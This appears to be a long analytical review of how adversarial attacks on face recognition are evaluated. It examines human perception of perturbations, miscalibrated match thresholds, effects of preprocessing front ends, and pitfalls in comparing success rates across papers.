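In 2021, Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues ran four query-based dodging attacks on 500 pairs of LFW photos, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to pick out the altered faces. Each worker first saw a clean face and one attacked at ε = 50, then judged ten photos, some clean and some attacked, as "altered", "not altered" or "can't tell". Eleven workers judged each photo, and human accuracy is the share of 100 photos that the majority judged correctly. All the attacked photos came from successful attacks.

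Each cell below gives the attack's success rate, then human accuracy.

| ε | NES | Bandits | Square | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85.2% / 47% | 89.2% / 42% | 85.8% / 71% | 40.6% / 56% |
| 14 | 91.6% / 56% | 94.8% / 49% | 93.0% / 60% | 63.4% / 55% |
| 16 | 95.6% / 64% | 98.2% / 60% | 96.0% / 95% | 80.0% / 55% |
| 18 | 98.6% / 61% | 99.8% / 56% | 99.0% / 99% | 91.8% / 55% |
| 20 | 99.8% / 60% | 99.8% / 54% | 99.8% / 97% | 97.8% / 59% |

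The tests of NES covered a wider range of ε. Raising ε from 10 to 50 increased the attack's success rate from 76% to 100% and human accuracy from 47% to 82%.

Square uses its whole perturbation budget on every photo, and its changes are easy to spot from ε = 16 upwards. At those settings, its final perturbations are more than twice as large as those of NES, so this doesn't show that Square's type of change is easier to see at the same size. By contrast, SimBA's success rate more than doubles across the table while human accuracy barely changes.

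### How much the accuracy figures can bear

With 100 photos per setting, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a margin of about 14. Square's fall from 71% to 60% as ε rises from 12 to 14 could be chance, but its jump to 95% at ε = 16 is too large to be. The rise for NES from 47% at ε = 12 to 64% at ε = 16 is probably real. NES and Bandits differ too little at any one ε to be ranked.

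Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that no attack reaches a 100% success rate while escaping human detection. Their table supports this, but one more success for one of the attacks would have made the conclusion much harder to defend. That attack, Bandits at ε = 20, fooled the system on 499 of 500 pairs, and human accuracy was 54% (margin of error about 44% to 64%), similar to what guessing would produce.

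Human accuracy also combines two abilities, catching altered photos and leaving clean ones alone. If half the photos are altered, an accuracy of 82% could mean that the workers caught 82% of the altered photos and wrongly flagged 18% of the clean ones, or that they caught 64% and flagged no clean photos. The difference matters a great deal to a guard who checks thousands of honest travellers, because the first case would mean wrongly flagging 18% of them. Workers who call every photo clean would still score 50%.

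The majority vote overstates how well individual workers do. If each of 11 workers independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 63% of the time. At 60% each, it is right about 75% of the time. So the 64% for NES at ε = 16 may come from individuals who do only slightly better than guessing. The strongly altered example at the start also helped the workers by showing them what to look for. But they never saw the original of the photo they were judging, which would have made many changes easier to find.

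### Does a larger norm mean a more visible change?

Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues also argue that the L2 norm and DSSIM measure visibility poorly because neither has a linear relationship with human accuracy. This test is too strict, because accuracy in a task like theirs stays near 50% while changes are too faint to see and cannot pass 100%. Even plotted against a perfect measure of visibility, accuracy would level off at both ends.

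A fairer test is whether settings with larger perturbations also have higher human accuracy. Across all 24 settings in the published results, the rank correlation between average L2 norm and human accuracy is about 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation for DSSIM is also 0.77. Both are fairly strong, given the noise in the accuracy figures.

Much of the correlation comes from the extremes, however. Among the 17 settings with an average L2 norm below 7, it drops to about 0.45. The L2 norm separates faint changes from gross ones, but it is much less useful in the range where a researcher would want to set a limit for "imperceptible". Sampling error accounts for some of the drop, because accuracy varies less within that range.

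Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues observe that attacks seem easier to see on brightly lit photos with a lot of visible skin. They don't measure this effect, but it fits the common experience that noise stands out on smooth surfaces. If the effect is real, the same ε would allow more visible changes on some faces than on others.

### Just-noticeable differences

In the experiment by Sen and colleagues (2019), each participant started from a clean photo of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time. They submitted the picture when it first looked different, which is the point called the just-noticeable difference. Participants could return to the original at any time, and could give up if they saw no change at the largest setting.

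In four extra trials to check attention, the picture stayed the same for 19 steps and became very noisy at the twentieth. Sen and colleagues kept only the participants who responded within two steps of that point in all four trials, which left 42 of the 68 participants.

Eight of the ten perturbations for each photo were simple patterns designed for the test. Each pattern changes s of the pixel values by exactly a grey levels and leaves the rest alone. For such a pattern, every pixel norm has a short formula:

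‖r‖ₚ = a × s^(1/p)

Setting p = 2 gives the L2 norm, and as p grows the norm approaches a, which is the L∞ norm. If two patterns change the same number of values by the same amount a, they have equal norms for every p. So if any pixel norm determined when people notice a change, people would notice both patterns at the same a.

The thresholds did not match what people could see. On the cat photo, one pattern changed 288 red values around the eyes and another changed 288 red values at scattered points, each by a grey levels. The median participant noticed the change to the eyes at a = 37 and the scattered change at a = 62, a difference that would almost never arise by chance (p = 0.0000095). At a = 50, both patterns have an L∞ norm of 50 and an L2 norm of about 849 grey levels, but most participants would have noticed the change to the eyes and not the scattered one.

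Colour also affects how visible a change is. On the panda photo, participants noticed scattered changes at a median of 31 when all three colours of a pixel changed together, but at 57.5 when only the red values changed. Both patterns again had 288 changed values.

Even more oddly, participants noticed a change to the center of the panda photo more easily than a change to the whole photo. The median participant noticed the pattern at a = 6 when it changed every value in a central square of 101 × 101 pixels, and at a = 9.5 when it changed every value in the photo. Yet at a = 8, the whole-photo pattern includes all of the square's changes. Sen and colleagues suggest that the black-and-white panda made the edge of the square stand out.

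### What carries over from animals to faces

Sen and colleagues' photo of a cat is enough to refute the hypothesis that a single norm works for every image. A norm could still work for all faces, but that seems unlikely, because the likely reason for their result (people look at eyes more than at fur) applies at least as well to faces.

The numbers do not transfer to face photos, so they don't show that people tolerate a change of 37 grey levels around a human eye. The patterns of isolated red dots also look nothing like the output of a face attack, which usually changes most of the photo by a small amount. And the participants were better placed to notice a change than a border guard or a friend scrolling through photos, because they knew one was coming and could return to the original.

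### Where a limit of 8 falls

Perturbations from real attacks are more useful for comparison with published thresholds. Sen and colleagues included FGSM and PGD noise, computed on Inception V3, a network that classifies everyday images. Their published medians can be converted to grey levels per value, since each photo has 299 × 299 × 3 values.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, gave viewers much less time. They showed a photo for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and another photo for one second, then asked whether the two photos were the same. Viewers made about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs of everyday photos. They called identical photos different 4.1% of the time, so a similar rate for altered photos means that almost nobody saw the change.

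| Study | Change | Viewing task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen and colleagues, panda | FGSM noise, about 4 grey levels per value | Own pace, original available | Median just-noticeable difference |
| Sen and colleagues, macaw | PGD noise, RMSE of about 2.0 | Own pace, original available | Median just-noticeable difference |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | L∞ limit of 2 | One second per photo | 7% of pairs called different |
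| Laidlaw and colleagues | L∞ limit of 4 | One second per photo | 11% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | L∞ limit of 8 | One second per photo | 39% |

A limit of 4 is close to invisible in a one-second glance, but about half of the attentive viewers who could check the original saw a change of that size. A limit of 8 is visible under both conditions. These figures support Li and colleagues' remark that noise is easy to see above an RMSE of 2, at least for a viewer who can compare the two versions. They give no reason to call an L∞ limit of 16 imperceptible.

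These results may not carry over to face recognition. The pictures show animals and objects, and people may be more sensitive to changes in faces. Laidlaw and colleagues also computed their attacks on networks hardened against such attacks, so the perturbations may have a different texture from those computed on an ordinary face model.

Even under fixed viewing conditions, the type of change affects how easily people notice it. On the macaw photo, PGD noise reached the just-noticeable difference at an RMSE of 2.0, while a pattern that moved every value towards mid-grey by the same amount reached it at 8.5. A limit based on the grey shift would therefore allow PGD noise at more than four times the RMSE at which the median viewer noticed it.

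### Do SSIM and LPIPS do better?

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) asked 18 people to rate 360 attacked images in a laboratory with controlled lighting. The researchers made the images from 12 everyday photos, using six attacks at five strengths. Viewers saw each image beside its original and rated the change from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). The table shows how well several measures agree with the average ratings. The researchers fitted a curve to each measure before calculating the linear correlation.

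| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most Apparent Distortion (MAD) | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 norm | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L∞ norm | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that pixel norms are unsuitable and that image quality measures should replace them. Their results justify this for L∞, which does far worse than the other measures, but the case for replacing L2 is weak. SSIM has a slightly higher linear correlation than L2 but a lower rank correlation. PSNR beats SSIM on both, but when all images are the same size it is only another way of writing the L2 norm, so the two have the same rank correlation. MAD, an image quality measure that face papers seldom report, does better than all of them.

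The correlations are high partly because the task is easy. The images range from apparently untouched to badly damaged, and almost any measure separates those. Sen and colleagues tested only images changed just enough for people to notice, for which a good measure should give nearly the same value every time. SSIM and distances between the internal features of Inception V3 both failed that test. The pixel norm with p = 3 varied least, but it still varied considerably.

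LPIPS has stronger support. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS value of each kind of attack with the share of image pairs that viewers called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet, an early image classifier. They report that L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

The 0.94 describes averages over many pictures, so it doesn't show that LPIPS predicts whether viewers will notice the change in one particular face. Attacks under the same LPIPS limit can also differ in how visible they are. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks that limit LPIPS distance instead of pixel changes. At the same limit of 0.5, viewers noticed one of them in 9% of pairs and the other in 27%. The more noticeable attack may use more of the limit, but it may also have found changes that people see and that barely affect AlexNet's activations.

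That second possibility is a problem for any measure that relies on a network. An attack can search for changes that the measure misses, just as it searches for changes that fool the face model. Such a measure can also overstate how visible a change is. In the macaw experiment, just-noticeable PGD noise moved the Inception features by 13.6 units, compared with 1.8 for just-noticeable red dots. This is to be expected, because the PGD attack targeted Inception itself.

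### Can people still recognise the person?

A more recent experiment tests "imperceptible" in its weakest sense, that people can still tell who is in the photo. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 181 people pairs of faces and asked whether both were the same person, not whether they could see an edit. Some pairs included a photo altered by BoundStyle, the researchers' own attack, which uses a face generator to change features such as age, pose and lighting. Its budget, β, limits how far the generator's internal code can change and has no fixed equivalent in grey levels.

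The next table compares people with the seven undefended networks in the same paper, each attacked with full access to the network. The network figures are averages of the published results for two photo collections.

| BoundStyle budget β | People correct | Networks correct, LFW | Networks correct, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | About 85% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
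| 1.5 | 57.3% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 45.8% | 37.1% |

People are less accurate than the networks at every budget, but they also start from a lower level, and both lose roughly the same number of percentage points. Many of the photos that fool the networks probably no longer look like the same person to a stranger, who would then make the same mistake as a network that answers "different person". Shapira and colleagues accept that β = 3 is a stress test rather than a realistic setting, but people's accuracy has already dropped by 20 points at β = 1. Friends of the person would probably do better than these participants.

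The results differ for DiffPrivate, an older attack that edits faces with a diffusion model. At its largest budget, people are right 47.0% of the time, while the networks average about 35.5% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face. Shapira and colleagues present evidence that DiffPrivate adds faint pixel noise on top of its visible edits. JPEG compression and similar filters, which remove fine noise, greatly weaken the attack, so part of its success seems to come from the kind of change a pixel norm is meant to limit.

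### A norm limit as a repeatable rule

A norm limit can still be defended as a rule for running tests, even if it does not model human sight. Anyone with the original and altered image files can check whether an attack stayed within the limit, and the result does not depend on the screen, the lighting or the viewer's patience. Sen and colleagues reject norms as an exact account of what people notice, but allow that they may be useful as approximations.

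Laidlaw and colleagues describe the changes allowed by the usual norm limits as nearly a subset of the changes people can't see. If so, a change with a small norm is almost always invisible, but an invisible change can still have a large norm, as when the whole picture shifts slightly. Their measurements support this description for L∞ limits of 2 and 4 when people look for one second, but not for a limit of 8, where viewers noticed the change in more than a third of pairs.

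The defence justifies using the limit, but not calling the changes "imperceptible". A paper can report success under an L∞ limit of 8 without testing whether viewers notice the changes. If it also claims that people won't notice the attack, it needs either a much smaller limit or evidence from people looking at faces.

### Do people in the industry care about visibility?

How much the mismatch matters depends on whether anyone is looking. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40 people working in industry, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Respondents saw examples of attacks constrained by a pixel norm and of attacks that are not, such as patches, coloured light and changes of style. They also read a description of each attack and its performance.

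Of the respondents, 78% considered the attacks without a norm limit more harmful in the real world, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. They rated the norm-limited attacks the least visible and the least harmful. Half said customers had already reported problems with visible attacks. More than half also warned against underestimating norm-limited ones.

With 40 respondents, the 78% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a majority is likely but its size is uncertain. Some other published figures, such as 96% and 24%, cannot be shares of 40 complete answers. A more basic problem is that the visible attacks in the survey were also the cheap ones. Respondents rated AdvColor, Cao and colleagues' own attack, the most threatening, and it needs only a printed portrait of the victim and a coloured lamp. They may have been reacting to its low cost rather than its visibility,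 since all of them agreed that low equipment cost matters when judging a threat.

Their opinions are also about how dangerous an attack seems, which can differ from how often it works in tests. Under the best laboratory conditions, AdvColor got 96% of its photos past a model that screens for printed faces. In small trials with randomly chosen colours and angles, it got 10.6% past one company's commercial product and 3.2% past another's.

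## What besides the perturbation threshold changes the success rate?

The match threshold and the front end can each change an attack's success rate by a factor of two, even when the altered files and ε stay the same. When Parlayıcı and colleagues rescored one set of dodging files, the attack succeeded 54.8% of the time with one front end and 24.4% with another. They also rescored an impersonation attack, and correcting the match threshold cut its success rate from 30.2% to 14.1%.

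### Calibrating the match threshold

Researchers often set the match threshold at a false accept rate of 1%. To find such thresholds, Parlayıcı and colleagues took 500 unaltered FFHQ photos that they kept out of the attack tests. They computed the cosine similarity of all 124,750 pairs and chose the score exceeded by 1% of them, or about 1,247 pairs. Each photo appears in 499 pairs, so the estimate is less precise than one from 124,750 independent pairs would be.

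The right similarity threshold depends on how the front end prepares the photo. One front end shrinks the whole photo, background included, to the network's input size, while another finds the face, straightens it and crops it. Photos of two different people score higher when whole than when cropped and aligned, which Parlayıcı and colleagues attribute to shared backgrounds and framing. A whole-photo test therefore needs a higher similarity threshold to keep false accepts at 1%.

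The four thresholds that most of the surveyed methods have copied since 2021 stay the same whatever the front end:

| Network | Copied threshold | Calibrated on aligned crops | Calibrated on whole photos | False accepts at the copied threshold, aligned crops | False accepts at the copied threshold, whole photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
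| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

On aligned crops, the copied thresholds give between 0.8% and 2.0% false accepts, fairly close to the nominal 1%. On whole photos, they give between 2.3% and 5.4%. This fits the history of the thresholds, since the earliest use Parlayıcı and colleagues could date is in the code for Adv-Makeup, a method tested on pre-aligned photos.

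FFHQ photos aren't labeled with names, so a few of the pairs could show the same person twice. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore repeated the calibration on 500 named people from CelebA-HQ. The copied thresholds gave false accept rates of 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops and 1.5% to 8.9% on whole photos. The difference could be due to chance only for FaceNet.

An older paper may have the same problem. *Protecting Facial Privacy* (2022), which introduced the makeup attack AMT-GAN, states a false accept rate of 1%, but in its CelebA-HQ results, unaltered photos pass for the victim 1.08% of the time on FaceNet and 12.68% on MobileFace. The test used only four victims, and some of them may resemble many people. Still, FaceNet has the lowest rate and MobileFace the highest, as in the calibration on named people.

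Setting the match threshold to allow 1% false accepts is a convention, even when the threshold is calibrated correctly. Yang and colleagues instead use the threshold that best separates a standard set of photo pairs, and some researchers allow 5% false accepts, which makes dodging harder.

### Why a low threshold distorts dodging and impersonation in opposite ways

For MobileFace with whole photos, the calibrated threshold is 0.402 and the copied one is 0.302. An altered photo with a similarity of 0.35 would be above the copied threshold but below the calibrated one.

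- In a dodging test, 0.35 is the similarity to the photo's owner. It is below 0.402, so with the calibrated threshold the system finds no match and the attack succeeds. It is above 0.302, so with the copied threshold the same photo counts as a failure.
- In an impersonation test, 0.35 is the similarity to the victim. With the calibrated threshold the attack fails, but with the copied threshold it succeeds.

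A match threshold that is too low therefore understates the success rate of dodging and overstates that of impersonation. Only photos that score between that threshold and the correct one are classified differently, so the size of the error depends on how many photos score in that range.

To test impersonation, Parlayıcı and colleagues ran AMT-GAN on 149 photos and scored the results as whole photos. Its average success rate over four networks was 30.2% with the copied thresholds and 14.1% with calibrated ones. The rate for DiffAM, the diffusion-based makeup attack, fell from 31.6% to 14.7%. In both cases, calibrating the thresholds removed more than half of the apparent successes without any change to the pictures. These figures come from the team's own runs of the released attack code, so we can't infer from them what the published success rates would be after the same correction.

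### Whole photos against aligned crops

Between finding the face and cropping it, a deployed system typically locates five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates, scales and shifts the photo until the landmarks are as close as possible to a fixed template. Tests of attacks usually skip some of this. Of the 13 methods that Parlayıcı and colleagues surveyed, seven feed the network the whole photo. Four crop the box that a detector draws around the face, without straightening it. Only TIP-IM, a 2021 tool for protecting one's own photos, aligns the face, and one method's front end is undocumented. (Three of the 13 have no public evaluation script, so those entries rest on the attack code or the paper.)

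To see how much this matters, Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same dodging files with both front ends. They calibrated a threshold for each front end and prepared the unaltered reference photo the same way as the altered one. If the detector found no face, they counted the attack as a success. The perturbation limits were again 16 grey levels for MI-FGSM and 26 at the peak for the attack with per-pixel limits.

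| Attack | Photos and target networks | Success, whole photo | Success, aligned crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | FFHQ, four standard networks | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Per-pixel limits | FFHQ, four standard networks | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| MI-FGSM | CelebA-HQ, four standard networks | 72.3% | 34.3% |
| Per-pixel limits | CelebA-HQ, four standard networks | 97.8% | 89.3% |
| MI-FGSM | FFHQ, three newer networks | 40.9% | 1.9% |
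| Per-pixel limits | FFHQ, three newer networks | 75.5% | 35.1% |

On the four standard networks, MI-FGSM loses 56% of its successes on FFHQ and the other attack loses 7%. On newer networks the other attack loses more than half, so its small loss is not a general property of the attack. The 7% figure is probably low partly because the attack's similarity scores on the standard networks are so far below the match threshold that a moderate rise changes few outcomes.

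The loss depends on ε for a similar reason. In the sweep from 8 to 32 grey levels, aligned crops lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 2.7 percentage points at a limit of 8, 22.2 at 16 and 5.2 at 32. The drop is small at 8 because hardly any attacks succeed to begin with, and at 32 because most succeed by a wide margin.

The match threshold also affects the comparison. With the copied thresholds, MI-FGSM's loss on FFHQ appears to be 19.3 points instead of 30.5, because those thresholds understate dodging success rates most on whole photos.

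These losses also occur with other alignment code. When Parlayıcı and colleagues used a standard face recognition library for all detection, alignment and scoring, MI-FGSM's success rate on one of the newer networks was 3.7%, compared with 3.0% for their own aligned version and 41.3% for whole photos. Results were similar on Face++, a commercial service. There, 13.1% of the MI-FGSM photos got past it, close to the 13.0% measured on aligned crops in the laboratory and far below the 72.0% on whole photos. That test used only 99 photos, and the service's recognition network is unknown, so the near-exact agreement is partly luck.

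The choice of reference photo also changes the success rate. On CelebA-HQ, MI-FGSM's whole-photo success rate was 74.7% when the system compared each altered photo with its own original. The rate rose to 92.1% when the system searched up to nine other photos of the same person and the attack had to avoid matching any of them. The search used a stricter match threshold because more comparisons give more chances of a false match. With aligned crops, the success rate was still 27.5 points lower in the second test.

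### How resampling weakens a perturbation

Parlayıcı and colleagues tested whether cropping removes the part of the perturbation that lies outside the face. They added the steps of the aligned front end one at a time and recorded the change in success rate after each.

| Step added | MI-FGSM | Per-pixel limits |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything outside the aligned crop | −4.7 points | −0.4 points |
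| Resample the face at the aligned scale | −26.6 | −9.5 |
| Rotate | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Use landmarks found on the altered photo | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −6.6 |

Resampling accounts for most of the loss in both attacks, though a different order might divide the loss differently. When a photo is shrunk from 256 to 112 pixels across, each new pixel represents about 2.3 old ones across. The aligned crop covers only about 199 of the old pixels across, so each new pixel represents about 1.8 of them, and the face appears 1.28 times as large. The network therefore receives a different blend of the altered pixels from the one the attack was fitted to, and changes that reinforced each other in the original blend can partly cancel out.

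Another experiment kept the scale and crop the same but moved the sampling points by half a pixel of the small image. MI-FGSM's success rate on IR152 fell from 66.0% to 10.5%, while that of the attack with per-pixel limits fell by at most 3.5 percentage points on any network. The attack with per-pixel limits is sensitive to scale instead. Its success rate on IR152 fell from 95.3% to 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times as large.

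In whole-photo tests, some of the success that looks like transfer between networks depends on a shared resizing step. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace all take images of 112 × 112 pixels, so when one of them is the target, it samples the photo at the same points as at least two of its three substitutes. FaceNet takes 160 × 160 and doesn't share those points with any substitute. Switching to aligned crops lowers MI-FGSM's success rate by 53.4 points on IR152 but only 2.7 on FaceNet. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made FaceNet sample the photo at the other networks' points, the drop on FaceNet in a separate test grew from 9.5 to 28.5 points.

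### Why TIP-IM moves the other way

TIP-IM computes its perturbation on the aligned face and then pastes the altered face back into the photo. Because the perturbation is computed on aligned faces rather than whole photos, Parlayıcı and colleagues predicted before running the test that TIP-IM would do better on aligned crops. Its average success rate was 17.8% on whole photos and 42.9% on aligned crops, with an increase on all four networks.

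The choice of front end can therefore change which attack looks best. In a comparison of four attacks, TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points on whole photos, but on aligned crops its success rate was within the range of the other three. The main test used an ε of 12 grey levels for TIP-IM, and its ranking still depended on the front end when the run was repeated at 16.

The test that produced the 42.9% used different substitute networks and imitated a different set of people from TIP-IM's published experiments, so it does not replicate them. TIP-IM also tries ten candidate faces at every step, so it uses more computation than the attacks it was compared with. These differences do not explain the reversal, because both front ends scored the same files.

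### Independent evidence from face detectors

Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested a related effect with no transfer between recognition networks at all. The attacker had the exact ArcFace model that the system used, but the system could crop the face with a different detector. They altered 3,000 photos of 300 people and set the match threshold at 5% false accepts. These are the success rates for MI-FGSM at ε = 8, for four of their seven detectors:

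| Detector used for the attack | Tested with MTCNN | Tested with OpenCV | Tested with Dlib | Tested with CenterFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 69% | 97% | 95% |
| OpenCV | 93% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Dlib | 64% | 32% | 100% | 88% |
| CenterFace | 67% | 31% | 88% | 100% |

Changing the detector cut LowKey's success rate from 100% to 22%, the largest drop in the study. Other changes of detector made almost no difference, especially between detectors that draw similar boxes. However, the overlap between boxes explained only a small part of the variation in the one case analysed (R² = 0.15).

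Croft and colleagues started from photos that were already aligned and tested only the crop. A full front end should reduce the differences between detectors, because alignment moves every face to the same template. As expected, when Parlayıcı and colleagues replaced MTCNN with another detector, RetinaFace, success on aligned crops changed by less than 2 points for both attacks.

Croft and colleagues also found that the interpolation filter used to shrink the photo had little effect. This fits the resampling explanation, in which the region and scale matter more than the filter. The result for MI-FGSM computed with nearest-neighbour resizing fits less well, because the network rated the altered photos as almost identical to the originals, with similarities of 0.87 to 0.99, whichever filter the system used.

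Their perturbation sizes are hard to verify. They report an average PSNR of about 12.5, equivalent to an RMSE of 60 grey levels, which is impossible under their stated limits of 8 and 12 if those are in grey levels. One of these figures must be wrong or on another scale. The discrepancy matters little for comparing detectors, because they all use the same files, but it makes the reported success rates hard to place on a success curve.

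### Where the front-end effect is weak

For impersonation, Parlayıcı and colleagues found no clear loss from the front end. AMT-GAN appears to lose 12.8 points on aligned crops with the copied thresholds, but it loses only 1.3 with calibrated thresholds, which is within the margin of error. DiffAM gains 8.1 points, almost all from MobileFace. The researchers' case against whole-photo testing therefore depends on their dodging results, but most of the papers they criticise report impersonation. For those papers, the match threshold is a more serious problem than whole-photo testing.

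MobileFace is also the exception in dodging, where the attack with per-pixel limits does 4.1 points better against it on aligned crops but worse against the other three networks. Parlayıcı and colleagues suspect this is because MobileFace gives strangers unusually high scores on whole photos, and a check of the score distributions partly supports this explanation.

The 56% loss for MI-FGSM also depends on input scaling. In the main test, the attack gave FaceNet, one of its substitute models, pixel values on the wrong scale. With the correct scaling for each substitute, the loss was 36%. Repeating a run on a different machine changed success rates by up to 6.3 points, but the direction of the front-end effect stayed the same.

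The study is a recent preprint, and Parlayıcı and colleagues developed the attack with per-pixel limits themselves. Its small loss on the standard networks makes their method look good, so the MI-FGSM results are better evidence, and the team bases most of its argument on them.

### One method, two published scores

The largest disagreement found in the published literature is over AMT-GAN's impersonation success rate on CelebA-HQ. *DiffAM* (2024) and *Adv-CPG* (2025) both report this rate at a nominal 1% false accept rate, but their figures differ by up to 23.7 points. Their results for MI-FGSM and unaltered photos help narrow down the cause.

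| Network | AMT-GAN in *DiffAM* | AMT-GAN in *Adv-CPG* | MI-FGSM in *DiffAM* | MI-FGSM in *Adv-CPG* | Unaltered in *DiffAM* | Unaltered in *Adv-CPG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 35.13% | 12.09% | 25.03% | 46.53% | 3.80% | 4.64% |
| IRSE50 | 76.96% | 53.26% | 45.79% | 70.57% | 7.29% | 5.74% |
| FaceNet | 16.62% | 4.87% | 2.58% | 27.09% | 1.08% | 1.06% |
| MobileFace | 50.71% | 47.95% | 45.85% | 58.94% | 12.68% | 13.27% |
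| Average | 44.9% | 29.5% | 29.8% | 50.8% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

AMT-GAN's success rate is 15 points higher than MI-FGSM's in one paper and 21 points lower in the other. Parlayıcı and colleagues treat this discrepancy as a sign that the test protocol varies from paper to paper, and note that neither paper documents the choice behind it. The match threshold probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because a different threshold would have changed the rates for unaltered photos, which are nearly the same in both papers. A different threshold would also have moved both attacks' success rates in the same direction.

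The difference more likely arose when the researchers made the altered photos. The figures in *DiffAM* for older methods are identical to those in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, so *DiffAM* almost certainly reprinted them. *Adv-CPG* uses different groups of photos and victims, and it may have run MI-FGSM with a different ε.

The choice of victim alone could produce a gap of this size. When Parlayıcı and colleagues ran DiffAM's released code against four victims, using the same makeup example each time, its success rate on IRSE50 ranged from 2% to 64%. For one victim, changing the makeup example raised the rate from 49% to 81%. They could not reproduce the published average of 75.79% over the four networks. Their run reached 31.6%, and averaging over five makeup examples closed only 15% of the difference.

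## Can attacks reported at different thresholds be compared?

Usually not, if each paper gives one success rate at one limit. Even within a single paper, the ranking of attacks can reverse when readers compare the changes the attacks actually made instead of their ε. The 2021 experiment by Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues contains such a case. (The comparison below is a rereading of their published averages, not a conclusion they draw.)

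| Attack and setting | Success rate | Average L2 norm | Average DSSIM | Average queries | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, ε = 12 | 40.6% | 3.51 | 0.010 | 2,978 | 56% |
| NES, ε = 12 | 85.2% | 4.71 | 0.015 | 4,331 | 47% |
| Bandits, ε = 12 | 89.2% | 4.96 | 0.016 | 3,796 | 42% |
| SimBA, ε = 20 | 97.8% | 4.78 | 0.016 | 4,286 | 59% |

At ε = 12, SimBA appears by far the weakest of the three attacks, but it also makes the smallest changes. At ε = 20, its average L2 norm lies between those of NES and Bandits at ε = 12, and its success rate is the highest of the three. The DSSIM and the number of queries are also similar, so larger changes or more queries don't seem to explain SimBA's higher success rate. However, SimBA at ε = 20 is also the easiest of the three to spot, as measured by human accuracy.

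This new ranking also has weaknesses. SimBA's ε doesn't directly bound the size of its changes, so the attacks didn't share a limit at ε = 12. The human accuracies are imprecise too. SimBA's 17-point difference from Bandits is slightly larger than the margin of error of about 14 points, but its 12-point difference from NES is within that margin.

An average norm also doesn't show how much the perturbation size varies between photos. An average of 4.8 could mean 4.8 on every photo, or 1.6 on half of them and 8 on the rest. Under a limit of 5, all of the first attack's successes would still count, but only half of the second's would.

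The paper doesn't say whether the averages include failed attempts. If they cover only successes, SimBA's average includes pairs that NES and Bandits failed on, which are presumably harder, so the averages understate its lead. If they include failures, the failed runs probably raise NES's average, so its successful perturbations would average less than 4.71.

### What two single results can settle

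Suppose one paper reports 70% success for one attack at a limit of 8, and another paper reports 60% for a different attack at a limit of 12. An attack's success rate can't fall as the limit grows, so the first attack would score at least 70% at 12, and the second would score at most 60% at 8. The first attack is therefore better at every limit from 8 to 12. The two results don't show which attack is better below 8 or above 12.

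If the attack with the smaller limit succeeds 60% of the time and the other succeeds 70%, the results don't show which attack is better at any given limit. In the transfer sweep by Parlayıcı and colleagues, MI-FGSM succeeds 25.2% of the time at a limit of 12 and 59.6% at 16. If two papers each published one of these results under a different name, the same attack would look like a weak one and a strong one, 34 points apart.

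Even when one attack has a higher success rate at a smaller perturbation limit, a fair comparison requires the same norm, target models, photos, match threshold and front end. In one test, changing only the front end cut MI-FGSM's success rate by more than half. A 10-point lead at a smaller limit is therefore weak evidence that an attack is stronger if the results come from two papers with different set-ups.

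The argument also assumes that each attack makes good use of a larger limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend checking this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences. They write that an attack is probably flawed if its success ever falls as the limit grows.

### Curves that cross

Two attacks tested at the same perturbation limit can be compared at that limit, but their ranking may change at another. In the clearest published example, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) ran PGD against image classifiers trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures. The table shows the share of pictures each model got wrong under attack, for four training methods designed to resist attacks.

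| L∞ limit (grey levels) | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margin and adversarial training | Margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 43% | 42% | 54% |
| 4 | 68% | 57% | 63% | 74% |
| 8 | 92% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a limit of 1, third at 4 and last at 8. All three limits are common in the field, so a paper's conclusion could depend on which one it uses. The experiment compares models under one attack, but rankings of attacks on one model can also change with the limit, because both comparisons use success curves and any two success curves can cross.

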